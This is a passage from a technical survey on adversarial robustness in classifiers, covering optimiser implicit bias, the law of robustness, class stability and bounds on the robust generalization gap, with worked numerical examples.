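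Gradient descent on the robust loss changes all the weights at once and approaches the direction (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has the largest robust margin for a given Euclidean norm. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which here is always the first, so it ends up at a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). That direction has the largest robust margin for a given ℓ1 norm.

| Weights | Robust margin in training | Ordinary margin on (2, −1, −1, −1, −1) | Robust margin on that input |
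|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 6.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Both classifiers resist the attack on the training example and classify the new input correctly, but only the second resists the attack on the new input. This advantage depends on the data, as it does with explicit ℓ1 limits. Gradient descent would do better if the class information were spread evenly over all five coordinates.

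This could explain why explicit norm penalties and caps have had mixed results, since they may control a norm that matters little for the attack in question. But a deep network has no single weight vector whose norm determines the robust margin, so it is much harder to say which norm its optimiser should favour.

### Smooth fits need many parameters

If the training labels contain noise, a model that fits them all must bend its predictions to match random errors. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from 2021, shows how steep such a model must be. Let p be the number of parameters and L the Lipschitz constant, the most by which the output can change per unit of input distance. As Li and colleagues state the law, fitting n noisy labels requires L to be at least about

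$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The argument assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian inputs and of points spread evenly over a sphere. Under this assumption, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over most of a high-dimensional distribution. A fixed function of this kind matches the noise in one label with probability about e^{−d/L²}, and in all n labels with probability about e^{−nd/L²}. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions. For one of them to match all the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

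To fit noisy labels on CIFAR-10, a network with 1.54 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant ten times as large as one with 154 million. The product of spectral norms is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, so an undersized network that fits these labels must also have a large product.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant has the same rescaling problem as its raw margin. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. Under isoperimetry and some further conditions, the class stability of a classifier that fits noisy labels is at most √(p/(nd)), up to constants. Fitting the data while keeping a constant average distance to the boundary therefore again takes about nd parameters.

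In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that stability rose with network width and correlated with test performance, while the usual norm-based measures were largely uninformative. This agrees with the weak results for spectral norms in the study of 1,344 networks. But von Berg and colleagues' bounds concern ordinary generalization, so the link to the robust gap is indirect.

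More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to the robust gap for squared loss. Let v be the part of the squared error that comes from noise in the labels and that no model can avoid on new data. Let a be the model's ordinary training loss. Within a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the output changes by at most Lε, so

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;\ge\;v-\big(\sqrt a+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

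With v = 0.25, a = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. With no attack, the lower bound is 0.24. The inequality therefore reflects ordinary overfitting to label noise, which persists under a weak attack, and does not explain why an attack would widen the gap. The guaranteed gap shrinks as Lε grows and reaches zero at Lε = 0.4.

More and colleagues also show that, for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant L, an attack at most doubles their upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of the squared losses. The maximum and minimum of such a function over a ball, as functions of the ball's centre, have the same Lipschitz constant as the original function. This supports the view that an adversary adds little complexity to a class whose smoothness is fixed. However, the resulting law for arbitrary data distributions is weak, because it requires L to grow only like n^{1/d},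 which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. More and colleagues report a sharper result for functions with small loss, and this result depends on the perturbation radius.

### Rival causes and causes of large norms

The expressive-power explanation is the most direct alternative to the norm-based one. If no network of a given size can be robust on new data, then any network of that size that is robust on its training data has a large gap, whatever its norms are. The stability explanation is also an alternative, because it attributes the gap to kinks in the loss and long training. But it overlaps with the norm-based explanation, because larger weight norms usually come with larger constants L and L_z, which make training less stable.

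The law of robustness could explain why norms grow, but only where networks fit noise. The optimiser's implicit bias could explain the growth more generally, because an optimiser that keeps one norm small may leave another larger than necessary.

The need to resist attacks on the training data also forces some growth, but perhaps not much. Take two training inputs from different classes at Euclidean distance D. To keep a margin of at least γ throughout both balls of radius ε, the difference between the two classes' scores must change by 2γ over a distance of D − 2ε. Since the scores' difference changes by at most 2P per unit of distance, where P is the product of spectral norms,

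$$P\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{D-2\varepsilon}.$$

Li and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in real datasets lie much further apart than the usual attack radius. If the distance D between classes is 20 times the radius ε, the attack raises this minimum by only 11%. In the VGG-19 experiments on CIFAR-10, the weights and margins together raised the bound about 42-fold, so the separation between classes doesn't explain most of that growth. The rest must come from the network's limitations, from the optimiser, or from a product of spectral norms that overstates how much the function stretches its inputs.

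A shortage of data counts both as an explanation that rests on weight norms and as one that does not. In the Gaussian model, too few examples leave noise in the weights, which makes their ℓ1 norm large relative to the margin, and the attack exploits that norm. The classifier therefore fails through its large norm, but limiting the norm cannot fix this, because with so few examples no algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack.
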